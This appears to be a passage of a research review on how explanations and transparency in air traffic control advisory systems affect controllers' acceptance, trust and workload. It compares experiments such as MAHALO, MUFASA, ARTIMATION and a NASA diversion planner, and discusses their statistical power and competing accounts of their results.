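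Ten of the 11 results favoured the closer half. The exception was the Italian 68-degree conflict with the bare line, where the farther half agreed more with the optimised advice (p = .031). With the full explanation, the closer half agreed more, but the difference was not significant (p = .094).

Controllers probably responded better to advice that used a separation they liked, but it is much less certain that explanation strengthened this preference. Westin and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the closer half became more positive or stayed the same as transparency increased, while the farther half generally became less positive. Six of the 11 significant differences occurred with the full explanation, but four occurred with the bare line and only one with the diagram alone.

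The team tested the gap between the halves separately under each display, but to support the pattern statistically, it needed to test whether the gap grew from one display to the next. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, the closer half also accepted more of the advice with the bare line and with the diagram, though not significantly more. A significant gap with the text and a non-significant gap without it may be almost the same size.

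### Could the experiment have missed an effect?

The 32 controllers responded to 576 advisories, 192 with each display, but each controller saw each combination of display, source and conflict only once. A single response is an unreliable guide to what a controller thinks of an advisory. The Shannon controllers, for example, rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions.

Analysing the countries and conflicts separately made a modest effect even harder to detect. Suppose the text raised agreement by 7 points on average, and the change had a standard deviation of 10 points across controllers. In a simple comparison of two displays, eighteen controllers would give about an 80% chance of a significant result. If the average rise were 4 points, the chance would drop to roughly one in three. Both chances would be lower with fourteen controllers.

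Controllers may have needed explanations less because they were familiar with the conflicts. They solved versions of each conflict six times in the first session, and saw it nine more times with advice. The order of the displays varied, so none always came last, but by the later runs many controllers probably knew what they wanted to do as soon as the conflict appeared. An explanation might matter more in a situation they had never seen.

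The conflicts were also easy to check without an explanation. Each involved only two aircraft, both at the same altitude. The simulator's tools were modelled on those at the Maastricht control centre and included one for checking separation, so controllers who saw only the line may not have been judging it by eye. MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* adds that the simulator could model detailed winds and slow responses from pilots, but that the team did not use all its features, to keep the experiment controlled. In busier or less predictable traffic, controllers would find it harder to work out for themselves what a proposed turn would do.

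The diagram may also have lowered acceptance scores, because it helped controllers improve an advisory as well as showing why it would work. A controller who saw open space beside the advised heading could change the heading by a few degrees for a better margin, and the team would score that as less acceptance. If the diagram helped some controllers trust the advice and others refine it, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

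Bonelli and colleagues list an end-of-session questionnaire that covered trust and perceived safety, among other things. Controllers answered it after seeing every display, so it could measure their overall opinion of the system but not whether an explanation had changed their trust.

### The guidelines the team drew

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) published twenty guidelines in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, based on the project's results and on feedback from controllers and workshops. They advise designers not to count on transparency to increase acceptance or agreement, since it might reduce both. Instead, transparency should help operators judge whether an advisory suits the problem. They also recommend displaying the constraints on a solution and letting controllers decide what information they see and when.

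The guidelines put more weight on personalisation. They identify target separation as the most suitable thing to personalise, which fits the comparison between closer and farther controllers. They recommend that a system look for the best solution and adjust it to the controller's preferences where sensible, rather than copy the controller outright. If the system departs from those preferences, it should be able to explain why its solution is better. The MAHALO displays explained what the system was aiming for, but none compared the system's solution with the one the controller would have chosen.

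The data do not fully support two other guidelines. According to one, advice modelled on the whole group adds no benefit for acceptance or agreement. But in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, controllers responded about as well to group advice as to personal advice, and much better than to optimised advice. According to the other, transparency helps most when the system and the operator work differently. That may be true if the benefit is a better-informed decision, but the experiment did not measure how well informed the decisions were. If the benefit is a more favourable response, the farther half of the controllers generally showed the opposite.

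Cocchioni and colleagues also suggest that the target separation would be enough explanation when time is short. This sounds practical, since a controller can read one number at a glance. But the experiment did not vary time pressure, and nobody saw the target separation without the diagram.

Before the simulations, the team outlined four kinds of system, based on whether the advice matched the controller's own approach and whether the controller could see the reasons for it. It called matching advice with visible reasons "Perfect AI" and matching advice without them "Confusing AI". After the simulations, Cocchioni and colleagues concluded that "Confusing AI" brought the greatest benefits, and that a system doing the right thing did not need transparency.

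Agreement with personal advice fell in the Italian 134-degree conflict, which gives the conclusion some support. The Italian 68-degree conflict counts against it, because controllers there preferred the optimised advice and did not recognise the personal advice as their own. The conclusion also assumes that the controller already knows the system is doing the right thing, but an explanation is one way to find that out.

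A revised version appeared the same year in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which combined the MAHALO guidelines with lessons from ARTIMATION, the project that displayed the trajectories its algorithm had explored. It recommends considering transparency for tasks without tight time limits, such as planning, and adds that transparency should help people build trust in AI tools. It also warns that the settings used to define an optimal solution may not suit a given operational situation, which fairly describes what happened with the optimised advice in Sweden.

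The team presented these guidelines, which cover explanations for operators, to experts at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA distinguishes such explanations from those meant for a system's developers. HAIKU, another European project, was also in the early stages of using the guidelines to design a digital assistant for coordinating air traffic over cities.

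## What have other experiments found about explanation and acceptance?

Other experiments have mostly found what MAHALO found. In four, researchers recorded whether people followed a system's advice under different amounts or forms of explanation, and none found a significant overall effect on acceptance. In one of the four, pilots trusted the system more and checked its advice less when they had more explanation. In a fifth experiment, controllers gave their opinions of three displays, and the two papers about it report different results for which display the controllers were more willing to use. All five experiments had between 9 and 21 participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

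### Three experiments on conflict advice

Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories*, tested conflict advisories on twelve aerospace students. The researchers expected that showing people some of a system's inner workings would help them understand it better and lead them to accept more of its advice. Transparency had no main effect on acceptance, but it interacted with conflict geometry, the way the two aircraft approach each other.

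An interaction like this can arise if explanation raises acceptance in some conflicts and lowers it in others, so that the two effects cancel out, or if it raises acceptance in some conflicts and does nothing in the rest, leaving an average effect too small to detect. The second seems plausible because some crossing angles are much harder to judge by eye than others, and an explanation has more to add in those cases. Twelve students are too few to support strong conclusions, and Goritzlehner and colleagues called the experiment exploratory and proposed a larger one with professional controllers.

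Later experiments did little to follow this up. MAHALO used two geometries but analysed them separately, so it did not test whether the display's effect differed between them. The next Delft experiment used only one geometry, the crossing conflict from the Swedish simulations. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) reported this experiment. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) also describes nine trainees and the same two factors, so it almost certainly reports the same experiment rather than a second null result.

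The trainees came from one class of Swedish controllers who had finished basic training. As in the Shannon experiment, they first solved the conflict by hand (here, four times) and later saw it again with advisories modelled on their own solutions or a colleague's. Each trainee saw both kinds of advisory on two versions of the solution space diagram.

One version showed the full diagram, with its triangular no-go zones. The other showed a heading band, a thin ring that marked only the headings blocked at the current speed. A trainee with the heading band could scroll through the other speeds in steps of 10 knots and piece the triangle together mentally. Both versions gave access to the same information, but the full diagram took much less work to read.

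The trainees accepted 26 of the 36 advisories, 13 of 18 with each display. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories modelled on their own solutions and 12 of the 18 modelled on a colleague's, a difference well within what chance would produce. Agreement ratings and response times did not differ significantly either.

Trainees nevertheless said that the full diagram made it much easier to understand the reason for a solution, although they also found it more cluttered. This does not clearly show better understanding without greater acceptance, because the diagram could only help trainees understand the traffic. Westin and colleagues point out that it did not necessarily explain why the system suggested one solution instead of another. Both versions were domain displays, and every trainee had one, so the experiment tested whether a domain explanation works better when it is easier to read. It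 did not test whether people accept more advice when they have a domain explanation than when they have none.

The comparison has a further problem. The trainees had recorded their own solutions using the heading band. With the full diagram, they tended to use speed changes slightly more often, though three people accounted for most of the increase. Westin notes that advice modelled on the earlier solutions may therefore not have matched what trainees wanted to do with the full diagram. If so, the "own" advice matched their preferences slightly less well in the condition where the researchers expected explanation to help.

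An experiment presented at a conference in Tallinn in 2019 comes closest to comparing agent and domain explanations directly. Its sixteen participants, split into two groups, worked with adaptive automation, which becomes more or less active as the situation changes. One group's display stated the variables the automation used in its reasoning, while the other's let people infer them. Everyone could preview the automation's solution next to their own. The groups did not differ significantly in acceptance, workload or frustration.

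Stating the variables is an agent explanation, since it describes what the software takes into account. Letting people work them out from the traffic is closer to a domain explanation. But the variables were the same in both groups, so the experiment compared two ways of conveying the same facts. In a direct comparison of agent and domain explanations, each group would learn something the other did not. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it could not have detected an equal rise in acceptance from both displays.

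The group with the stated variables also received more short-term collision alerts, and its automation was active for longer. The groups were so small that these differences may only reflect who happened to be in each one. Even so, the groups may have been judging advice in different circumstances, which complicates the comparison. Two years later, Berning still listed the combination of agent and domain transparency as a question for future research.

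### Pilots trusted the planner more and checked it less

NASA tested explanations on a different kind of advice while studying how airliners might fly with smaller crews, helped by a ground operator who supports several aircraft at once. If an aircraft cannot land at its destination, software called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends another airport and runway. It uses the weather, the terrain, the runway and the state of the aircraft to estimate the risk of each option within 200 nautical miles.

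Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, had twelve airline pilots play the ground operator. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft to divert in each. There were three displays, and every pilot used each of them for two scenarios:

- The first gave the recommended airport and runway, the type of approach and the distance.
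- The second added the probability of landing at the first attempt, for example 55%.
- The third also gave reasons, such as the conditions on the route, on the approach or at the runway.

Pilots could open the airport weather broadcasts and approach charts with all three displays, so the explanations saved them the work of finding and combining that information. The best option had a success probability of at least 80% for half the aircraft and 40% to 65% for the other half.

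Trust rose with each addition to the display (F(2,22) = 4.39, p ≈ .025). The pilots looked up the weather or charts behind the recommendation more than 60% of the time when the display showed only the recommendation, and between 28% and 44% of the time when it also showed the probability. The difference across displays was significant (p = .015).

Pilots looked things up about as often with the third display, which added the reasons, as with the second. Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons played little or no part in the decision to check. If so, the change in behaviour came from a single number, which predicts the outcome and gives little information about how the software reached its choice.

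Pilots also asked the planner about other airports, and here the level of risk mattered.

| Pilots who explored other options | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

When the display showed good odds for the recommended runway, pilots mostly stopped looking for alternatives. When it showed poor odds, they kept looking, although every alternative was worse by the planner's estimate. They seem to have believed the estimate but doubted that the planner had found the best option. This is reasonable, since the display did not compare the recommended runway's odds with those of the next best. A contrastive explanation, which would have made that comparison, might have spared pilots the search. In the interview afterwards, one pilot suggested improving the software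 with a decision model that was in effect the one it already used.

Sadler and colleagues found no significant effect of transparency on agreement (p > .10), although their abstract lists higher agreement among its benefits and their conclusion says it played a significant role in agreement. Agreement was between 73% and 95% throughout, which left little room for a rise. The number of pilots who followed every recommendation for low-risk aircraft rose from five with the first display to eight with the second, then fell to seven with the third. For high-risk aircraft, it rose from five to six, then fell to two. Nobody tested the fall from six to two separately, but it offers little support for the idea that giving reasons makes people comply.

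Risk had a significant effect on agreement (p = .046). Sadler and colleagues write in the results that agreement increased with risk, but in the discussion that it decreased. The percentages fit a decrease.

So these pilots trusted the planner more without following it significantly more often. Westin reviews a study by Cramer and colleagues that found the opposite for a system that recommended works of art, where explanations increased acceptance but had no effect on trust. In two other studies Westin reviews, inexperienced operators supervising a simulated military ground vehicle grew more trusting as the display gave more information about the vehicle's reasoning and predictions.

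People can also come to trust a system that explains nothing. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues had Spanish operational staff try two prototypes, one of which spread flights out a day in advance so that no sector would be overloaded. The staff said that trust would come from continued use of an effective tool. They already trusted an existing program that assigns delays, even though they cannot see how it works, because it solves the problem. The study did not compare different amounts of explanation, so it offers the staff's opinions rather than a measured effect. Still, those opinions suggest a limit to the NASA result. The pilots rated their trust after only two scenarios with each display, when they had little experience of the planner, and an explanation may matter more at that stage than after a year of use.

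### Controllers liked the plain solution best

Researchers on ARTIMATION, the European project that displayed what its algorithm had explored, mainly wanted to know what controllers thought of the displays. They measured this with questionnaires, interviews and recordings of brain activity.

The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate solutions, keeps mostly the better ones, and combines and alters them over many rounds. Each candidate was a set of flight paths. The algorithm scored it on how long any conflict lasted, how long the paths were and how many instructions the controller would have to give. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three ways of presenting the winner:

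- The plain solution showed the flight paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added the other paths that the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and conflicting ones in red.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, then a less efficient alternative, and then the last moment at which the controller could still act.

The researchers call the plain solution a "black box", but it gave more information than the bare heading line in MAHALO. The plain solution showed how far apart the aircraft would pass, so a controller could check the most important thing without further explanation.

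The participants were eleven experts and ten students who had nearly finished their course. Most of the experts were instructors, and the rest were former controllers who had moved into research or training. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and then answered questions. They saw each display in three conflicts, the first as a warm-up.

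Participants rated the plain solution as significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) or the storyboard (p < .001). The acceptability rating combined two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking the interface, so it measured acceptance of the display rather than of particular advice. Participants also understood the plain solution better than the storyboard (p = .030). Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

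The result was due to the experts, all eleven of whom said in interviews that they preferred the plain solution, mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. The students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Hurter and colleagues report that students generally favoured the heat map for its visual appeal, but that six of the ten chose the plain solution for future use, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Perhaps some students liked looking at the heat map but did not want to work with it.

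The averages reported with these tests may come from only nine participants, in which case they do not describe the same group as the tests. Nearly all of them are multiples of one-ninth, such as 4.11 and 3.56, which would be very unlikely if 21 people had answered.

### Two papers with opposite results

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) compare the plain solution with the heat map, leaving out the storyboard. Their participants match those in the earlier paper in number, age and sex, so these are apparently the same people. Their conclusion is much more favourable to explanation. They found that the heat map reduced mental workload (p = .034) and made participants more willing to use the system (p = .048).

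Cartocci and colleagues measured willingness to use with the same two statements that Hurter and colleagues had combined under acceptability. The two papers report opposite significant preferences on those statements, one for the plain solution over the heat map and the other for the heat map. Their data differ slightly, because Hurter and colleagues included the storyboard and used two conflicts per display after the warm-up, while Cartocci and colleagues used one. But it would be surprising if those differences alone reversed a significant preference.

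The interviews make the later result harder to accept. Cartocci and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the heat map differed between experts and students (p = .427), which implies that the experts were more willing to use it as well. Yet the same experts had unanimously said they preferred the plain solution, which Cartocci and colleagues also report. The project has published its data, so someone could check which analysis is right. Until then, the interviews are the better guide to what the experts wanted, and the questionnaire is not good evidence for either side.

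The workload result does not have this problem, because it came from electrodes on the scalp. Mental effort tends to strengthen slow theta waves at the front of the head and weaken alpha waves towards the back, so the researchers used the ratio of theta to alpha to measure workload. The ratio was lower with the heat map for both experts and students. In the interviews, however, controllers said that the more detailed displays took longer to analyse and could add to their workload. The recording covered one conflict at a time, with no other traffic to manage, whereas the controllers may have been thinking of a full sector.

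The display accounted for only about 1.6% of the total variation in this ratio, because the ratio varied far more between people than within each person. Cartocci and colleagues tested four outcomes. If the heat map affected none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value of .034 or lower.

They also calculated an index meant to measure acceptance from the difference in alpha waves between the right and left sides of the forehead. More activity on the left is supposed to reflect an inclination to approach something. The index was somewhat higher with the heat map, but not significantly (p = .070). It is doubtful that the index measures the kind of acceptance that matters for advice. In the earlier analysis, the experts scored highest on it with the storyboard, although none of them preferred that display. Hurter and colleagues suggest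 that the index captures an instinctive reaction, while the questionnaires capture a considered one. Even if this is right, a controller needs a considered reaction to decide whether to accept an advisory.

Neither paper compares the displays by how often participants drew solutions that matched the advice. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measures of performance such as speed, accuracy or errors.

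### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Participants | What differed between displays | Effect on acceptance | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goritzlehner and colleagues | 12 students | How much of the system's inner workings people could see | No main effect | Effect on acceptance varied with conflict geometry |
| Westin and colleagues, 2015 and 2016 | 9 trainees | Heading band or full solution space diagram | None, 72% accepted with each | Trainees found the full diagram clearer but more cluttered |
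| Tallinn conference, 2019 | 16 people in two groups | Variables stated or left to be inferred | Not significant | No significant difference in workload or frustration |
| Sadler and colleagues | 12 pilots | Recommendation, then success probability, then reasons | Not significant | More trust, less checking |
| ARTIMATION, Hurter and colleagues | 21 controllers and students | Plain solution, heat map or storyboard | Plain solution rated more acceptable as a tool | All 11 experts preferred the plain solution |
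| ARTIMATION, Cartocci and colleagues | Apparently the same 21 | Plain solution or heat map | More willing to use the tool with the heat map | Lower workload in brain recordings |

Apart from the interaction with geometry, the significant effects of explanation were on ratings, checking or brain activity. The lack of other significant effects on acceptance may be partly due to how it was measured, so it doesn't show that explanations only change how people feel about a system. A rating can pick up a small shift in opinion, but someone who would have accepted an advisory anyway presses the same button even if an explanation makes them slightly happier to accept it. Acceptance was also already high in several of these experiments. A small effect would therefore be harder to detect in acceptance than in trust.

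### What can 9 to 21 people show?

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. It depends on the number of participants and the size of the effect relative to the variation in the results. Researchers usually call an effect of half a standard deviation moderate.

The table shows how well simple comparisons of two displays would perform at the usual threshold of p < .05. For the two-group design, we use the standard deviation of people's scores, because each person sees only one display and so has no change in score to measure.

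| Participants | Chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation | Effect needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 9, each using both displays | 26% | 1.07 standard deviations |
| 12, each using both displays | 35% | 0.89 |
| 16, in two groups of 8 | 15% | 1.51 |
| 21, each using both displays | 59% | 0.64 |
| 34, each using both displays | 81% | 0.50 |

An experiment with nine trainees would therefore miss a moderate effect about three times out of four. The two-group design is the least likely to detect one, even though it has more people than two of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, it would need about 128 people, which is more controllers than almost any researcher can recruit.

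Accept-or-reject responses make a difference between displays even harder to detect. The trainees accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each display, but this is weak evidence of no difference. If each response is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost 30 percentage points in favour of one display to almost 30 in favour of the other. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 72% to 82% with reasonable certainty would take roughly 280 advisories per display, and even MAHALO had only 192.

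Each of the twelve NASA pilots handled twelve diversions with each display, which gives a steadier picture of each pilot's behavior than a single response would. But more advisories per pilot can only partly make up for having so few pilots, because another pilot might have behaved differently from all twelve.

Low power also makes significant results less reliable. With twelve people and two displays, the average difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.3, the measured difference would be significant only if chance had more than doubled it. The effects on trust and checking in the NASA study and the workload result from ARTIMATION may be real, but they are probably smaller than measured.

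### Could the results be combined?

The four null results on acceptance are weak evidence against a moderate effect, although counting significant results is a poor way to combine small experiments. If explanation shifted acceptance by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, in every experiment, all four would miss it about 27% of the time, given the power shown above for each experiment's size and design. If explanation had no effect, all four would give null results about 81% of the time. The observed results are therefore about three times as likely if explanation has no effect as if it has a moderate effect in every experiment. They provide almost no evidence about a small effect, which these experiments would nearly always have missed.

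A meta-analysis estimates the size of the effect in each study and averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers would need the average difference between displays and its spread from every experiment, including those where the difference was not significant, because the words "not significant" alone give them no estimate to average.

They would also have to decide which results to average. The success probability in the NASA study and the triangles in the trainee experiment both count as greater transparency, but they give people quite different information. If one raised acceptance and the other lowered it, an average near zero would describe neither effect. A more useful analysis would separate domain explanations, agent explanations and predicted outcomes, and would distinguish following advice from trusting or liking the system. With so few experiments,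 some of those groups would contain only one or two.

Some of these experiments were also reported more than once, so anyone pooling the results who counted papers instead of people could easily find twice as much evidence as there is. The nine trainees appear in two papers and in Westin's thesis. The NASA pilots' trust ratings appear in a separate paper by Lyons and colleagues, and the ARTIMATION participants apparently appear in both of the papers that disagree about them.

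## Why can a clearer explanation lower acceptance?

A clearer explanation may lower acceptance by showing operators that the advice differs from what they would have done. The MAHALO team suggested this to account for why some controllers responded less favourably when the display gave more information. It is the best-developed account, but nobody has tested it directly, and simpler accounts fit some of the same results.

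### A gap of 2.6 miles

In the earlier example, aircraft A and B are flying west and north towards the same point, and the system advises A to turn 15 degrees left, for a closest point of approach (CPA) of 7.4 miles. A controller who likes to leave 10 miles would need a turn of about 20 degrees. If the display shows only the new heading, the advised turn may look wide enough, and the controller may accept it. If the display also states the CPA, the controller can see that it is 2.6 miles short and adds 5 degrees to the turn. A colleague who prefers 7 miles accepts the advice more readily when the CPA is shown, because it removes any doubt about the margin.

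Whether average acceptance falls depends on how controllers judge advice that doesn't state the CPA. Suppose they estimate it by eye, their estimates are normally distributed around 7.4 miles with a standard deviation of 2 miles, and they accept only if the estimate reaches their preferred distance. Stating the CPA would then lower acceptance from about 10% to 0% for the controller who wants 10 miles and raise it from 58% to 100% for the one who wants 7 miles. Their average acceptance would rise from 34% to 50%.

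For acceptance to fall, controllers have to accept unexplained advice unless they notice something wrong with it. Both controllers would then accept the bare heading, but only one would accept the heading with its CPA. This behavior is plausible, at least in experiments that promise safe advice. Westin reports that in the simulation where five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, none of them inspected the conflict before accepting.

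The account also applies only to differences that the controller could not already see. A bare heading line shows which aircraft the system would turn and in which direction, but not the system's target separation. MAHALO's controllers had a tool for measuring separation, though, so they may have worked out the target themselves. The split between controllers closer to and farther from the optimised advice fits the account but does not prove it.

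### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Strategic conformance covers both a system's solution and the reasoning that seems to lie behind it. Controllers who see only the solution infer the reasoning, much as they would with a colleague. If the system proposes the turn they had in mind, they are likely to assume that it reasoned as they did. An explanation can show them that it didn't. A controller who wants 7 miles of separation and gets a 15-degree turn may like the advice less after learning that the system was aiming for 5 miles and rounded up. The turn is the same, but the controller now has a reason to expect less separation from the system's future advice.

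The clearest evidence that a match matters comes from MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation), the European project behind the Shannon experiment. Its method builds on an earlier study by Fuld and colleagues, in which operators watched disguised recordings of their own work. According to Westin, the operators were more willing to blame the automation than themselves for faults that were their own.

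In MUFASA, the sixteen controllers solved each of four conflicts four times before they saw any advice. A replay of a controller's own solution kept the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction. A colleague's solution differed in the choice of aircraft, the instruction, or both. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

Controllers accepted more of their own solutions than of their colleagues', and they answered faster when the solution was their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. None of the advice came with an explanation, and the display was the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows that controllers notice and prefer advice that matches their own solutions, but it cannot show what happens when an explanation makes a mismatch more obvious.

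Sources differ slightly on how many of their own solutions the controllers rejected. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*, a web page about the follow-up work, gives 61 of 256, or 23.8%. Westin's later thesis gives 64, or 25%. That figure is consistent with the thesis's total of 337 acceptances, because 64 rejections leave 192 of the controllers' own solutions accepted, in addition to 145 of their colleagues'.

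### Why reject your own solution?

The follow-up work examined three possible causes: the display, controllers' consistency, and a bias against automation or against advice from any source. In the display study, the nine trainees accepted the same share of advice with both versions of the solution space diagram.

Westin reviewed the conflicts that controllers had solved by hand and counted a controller as consistent if at least three of their four solutions followed the same pattern. Controllers were less consistent when their solutions were compared in more detail. In one Shannon conflict, all sixteen controllers consistently sent the same aircraft ahead of the other. In another, only seven were consistent about which aircraft went first, and only one consistently gave the same instruction in the same direction. Controllers were also inconsistent about the exact size of a turn or speed change,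 even when Westin grouped the values in steps of 10 degrees or 10 knots.

The separation depends largely on the size of the turn. In the example, 5 degrees changes the separation by about 2.4 miles, so a controller who turned A by 15 degrees last month and would turn it by 20 today has changed the margin considerably while still sending A behind B. Westin also cites research in which controllers aimed for different separations depending on how busy they were. If the preferred margin varies like this, the gap that an explanation exposes will vary too.

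Controllers' stated preferences are not a reliable guide either. Westin asked the fourteen Swedish participants how they would solve the crossing conflict they had just worked on. Four said they would turn the westbound aircraft behind the northbound one, and nobody suggested the reverse. Yet turning the northbound aircraft behind the westbound one had been the most common solution that moved only one aircraft.

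Westin and colleagues conclude that this variability could explain why the Shannon controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. A rough calculation suggests that it explains only part of the figure. If a controller uses a favourite solution three times out of four and one alternative otherwise, a recording picked at random would differ from what the controller wants today 37.5% of the time. If controllers rejected those recordings as often as they rejected a colleague's solution, about 43% of the time, and accepted all the others, they would reject about 16% of their own solutions. To reach 25%, more than half of the recordings would have to differ from what the controller now wanted. That many could differ if every small difference in a turn counted, but controllers should also accept small differences more readily than a colleague's quite different plan.

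Some of the remaining rejections may come from the instructions. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for one they preferred. Controllers had also seen how their first attempts turned out, and may have changed their minds about them. Some of the replays were also not exact, since Westin and colleagues say that the Shannon advisories mixed exact copies with solutions averaged over several attempts.

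The evidence for bias is weaker. Five experienced controllers worked through two sessions, one with advice supposedly from another controller and one with advice supposedly from automation. Both sessions used the same mixture of the controllers' own solutions and a colleague's. The controllers accepted nearly all the advice, so their decisions could hardly show a bias. In a questionnaire afterwards, they marked their preference on a line between "human" and "automation". On average, they rated the human as safer and more efficient, but by less than 10% of the scale. They leaned towards the human by 19% when asked whose solutions were more like their own, although the two sources did not differ in this. Two of the five gave neutral answers to every question, so the average preferences come from the other three.

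If the preference is real, the perceived gap depends partly on who controllers think is advising them. An agent explanation might then lower acceptance somewhat just by reminding them that a program made the choice. The Shannon experiment cannot test this, because all its controllers believed the advice came from automation.

### Does matching advice need less explanation?

The table applies the four labels that Bonelli and colleagues gave to combinations of conformance and transparency to the controller who wants 10 miles.

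| | Reasons hidden | Reasons visible |
|---|---|---|
| Advice differs from the controller's own solution | "Stupid AI": turn 15 degrees | "Peculiar AI": turn 15 degrees, because the target is 7 miles |
| Advice matches the controller's own solution | "Confusing AI": turn 20 degrees | "Perfect AI": turn 20 degrees, because this controller usually leaves about 10 miles |

The labels use the controller's preference as the standard, describing advice that matches it as "the right thing" and other advice as "strange". But 7.4 miles is legal, and the 15-degree turn delays A by 21 seconds, compared with 39 for the 20-degree turn, so an airline might well consider the 15-degree turn the right one.

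Westin argues that advice matching the operator's own solution needs less explanation, because the operator can understand it without being told the reasons. On this view, an explanation should help most when the advice differs from that solution. The preference-gap account implies the opposite, because explaining differing advice can show operators the gap between it and what they prefer.

The two ideas are compatible if explanations serve different functions. "Target separation: 7 miles" tells the controller how large the gap is, while explaining that a 10-mile margin would add another 18 seconds gives a reason to accept it. MAHALO's text stated only the system's target and purpose, so it was better suited to showing a gap than to justifying it.

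There is little evidence for Westin's claim so far. The trainee study tested it by predicting that a match would matter only with the less informative display, but the results did not support the prediction. Agreement was highest for a colleague's solution shown with the full diagram, but the differences between conditions were tiny compared with the variation among trainees (p = .954). The MAHALO ratings add little evidence, because Swedish controllers said they understood most of the advice even with a bare line, whether or not it was personal.

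Even when advice matches a controller's usual solution, the controller cannot tell from it whether the system considered a third aircraft, or whether it will give equally familiar advice in heavier traffic. Controllers may also want to know that the system is imitating them. Westin suggests that a system could explain a turn by stating that the controller usually solves such conflicts that way, and asks whether this would strengthen or cancel the effect of a match. The MUFASA experiment could not test this because it depended on keeping the imitation secret.

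### What personalised advice gives up

Personalised advice adds 18 seconds of delay in this one conflict for the controller who wants 10 miles. That delay may be acceptable if the controller would have made the larger turn anyway. Even then, the system has saved some effort without improving the solution, and it has missed a chance to show that a smaller turn would be enough.

Personalising can also preserve poor habits. A controller who often turns the faster of two aircraft behind the slower one will get that solution back as advice, with the apparent authority of a computer. Westin proposes that the system learn only the good strategies. It could also apply a model of the controller's own rules more consistently than the controller does, but such a model works badly when it omits a relevant factor. Someone also has to decide which habits are good, even though several solutions are usually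 acceptable and controllers disagree about them.

Systems that reinforce each controller's personal style can also cause problems for colleagues. Controllers work in pairs and hand over traffic to each other, so they need to understand what the other person was doing. With such systems, the controller taking over inherits unfinished solutions that may look odd.

Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advice that closely matches the operator's own approach and moving away from it as trust grows, so that the system gradually becomes a trainer. In the example, it might begin by advising 20 degrees and work down to 15 over several months. But operators would have learned to trust the system while it agreed with them, which doesn't show that its advice is good. Westin warns that conformance can raise trust and acceptance regardless of the quality of the advice. The plan is also hard to combine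 with explanation. If the display shows the CPA, the controller will see the margin shrink from 9.8 miles to 7.4, and acceptance may fall just as the training begins. Leaving the CPA out would mean changing the controller's practice without telling them.

A system that knows a controller's preference could avoid this by explaining how its own proposal differs. It must already have calculated the 20-degree turn to imitate the controller, so it can compare the two turns and show what the smaller one saves. Westin makes a similar point and suggests that advice may be most valuable when it departs from the operator's habits for a good reason.

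### Could the cause be something simpler?

Reading time, clutter and workload all depend on how much information the display shows, regardless of its content. Any of them could lower acceptance, even for an operator who agreed with the system completely.

The Shannon results make reading time and workload less convincing as causes of lower acceptance. Controllers there took 4.7 seconds on average to accept an advisory and 6.9 seconds to reject one, and they accepted more in busy traffic than in quiet traffic. Pressure seems to have increased acceptance in that experiment, so one would expect an explanation that only used up time and attention to increase it too. MAHALO also found no significant effect of its displays on workload or response time, although it could have missed a small effect. The trainees complained about clutter in the full diagram but accepted as much advice as before. Clutter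 might still matter on a worse display or in denser traffic.

A better rival to the preference-gap account is that the explanations didn't address what controllers wanted to know. A controller who would have turned A by 20 degrees wants to know why the system chose 15. The solution space diagram shows that both turns are safe, which the controller probably knew. If so, the explanation fails to persuade, and it may also draw attention to alternatives the controller had not considered. Both accounts can be true, because a controller who has just noticed a gap has more reason to ask what justifies it.

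The fall may also be due to chance, since in MAHALO it was only a tendency, without a significant main effect.

| Account | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference gap | Acceptance falls only for advice far from the operator's preference, and operators change the advice towards that preference | State the CPA for advice that matches the operator's usual margin and for advice that does not |
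| Reading time | Any text of the same length lowers acceptance, especially with a short deadline | Vary the deadline and include text unrelated to the advice |
| Clutter | The same facts in a tidier layout do not lower acceptance | Compare two layouts |
| Extra workload | The fall is largest in busy traffic, and workload ratings rise with it | Vary the amount of traffic |
| Wrong question | Stating the target does not help, but a comparison with the operator's own solution does | Compare the two texts |
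| Chance | The fall does not recur | Repeat the experiment with more operators and an analysis plan fixed in advance |

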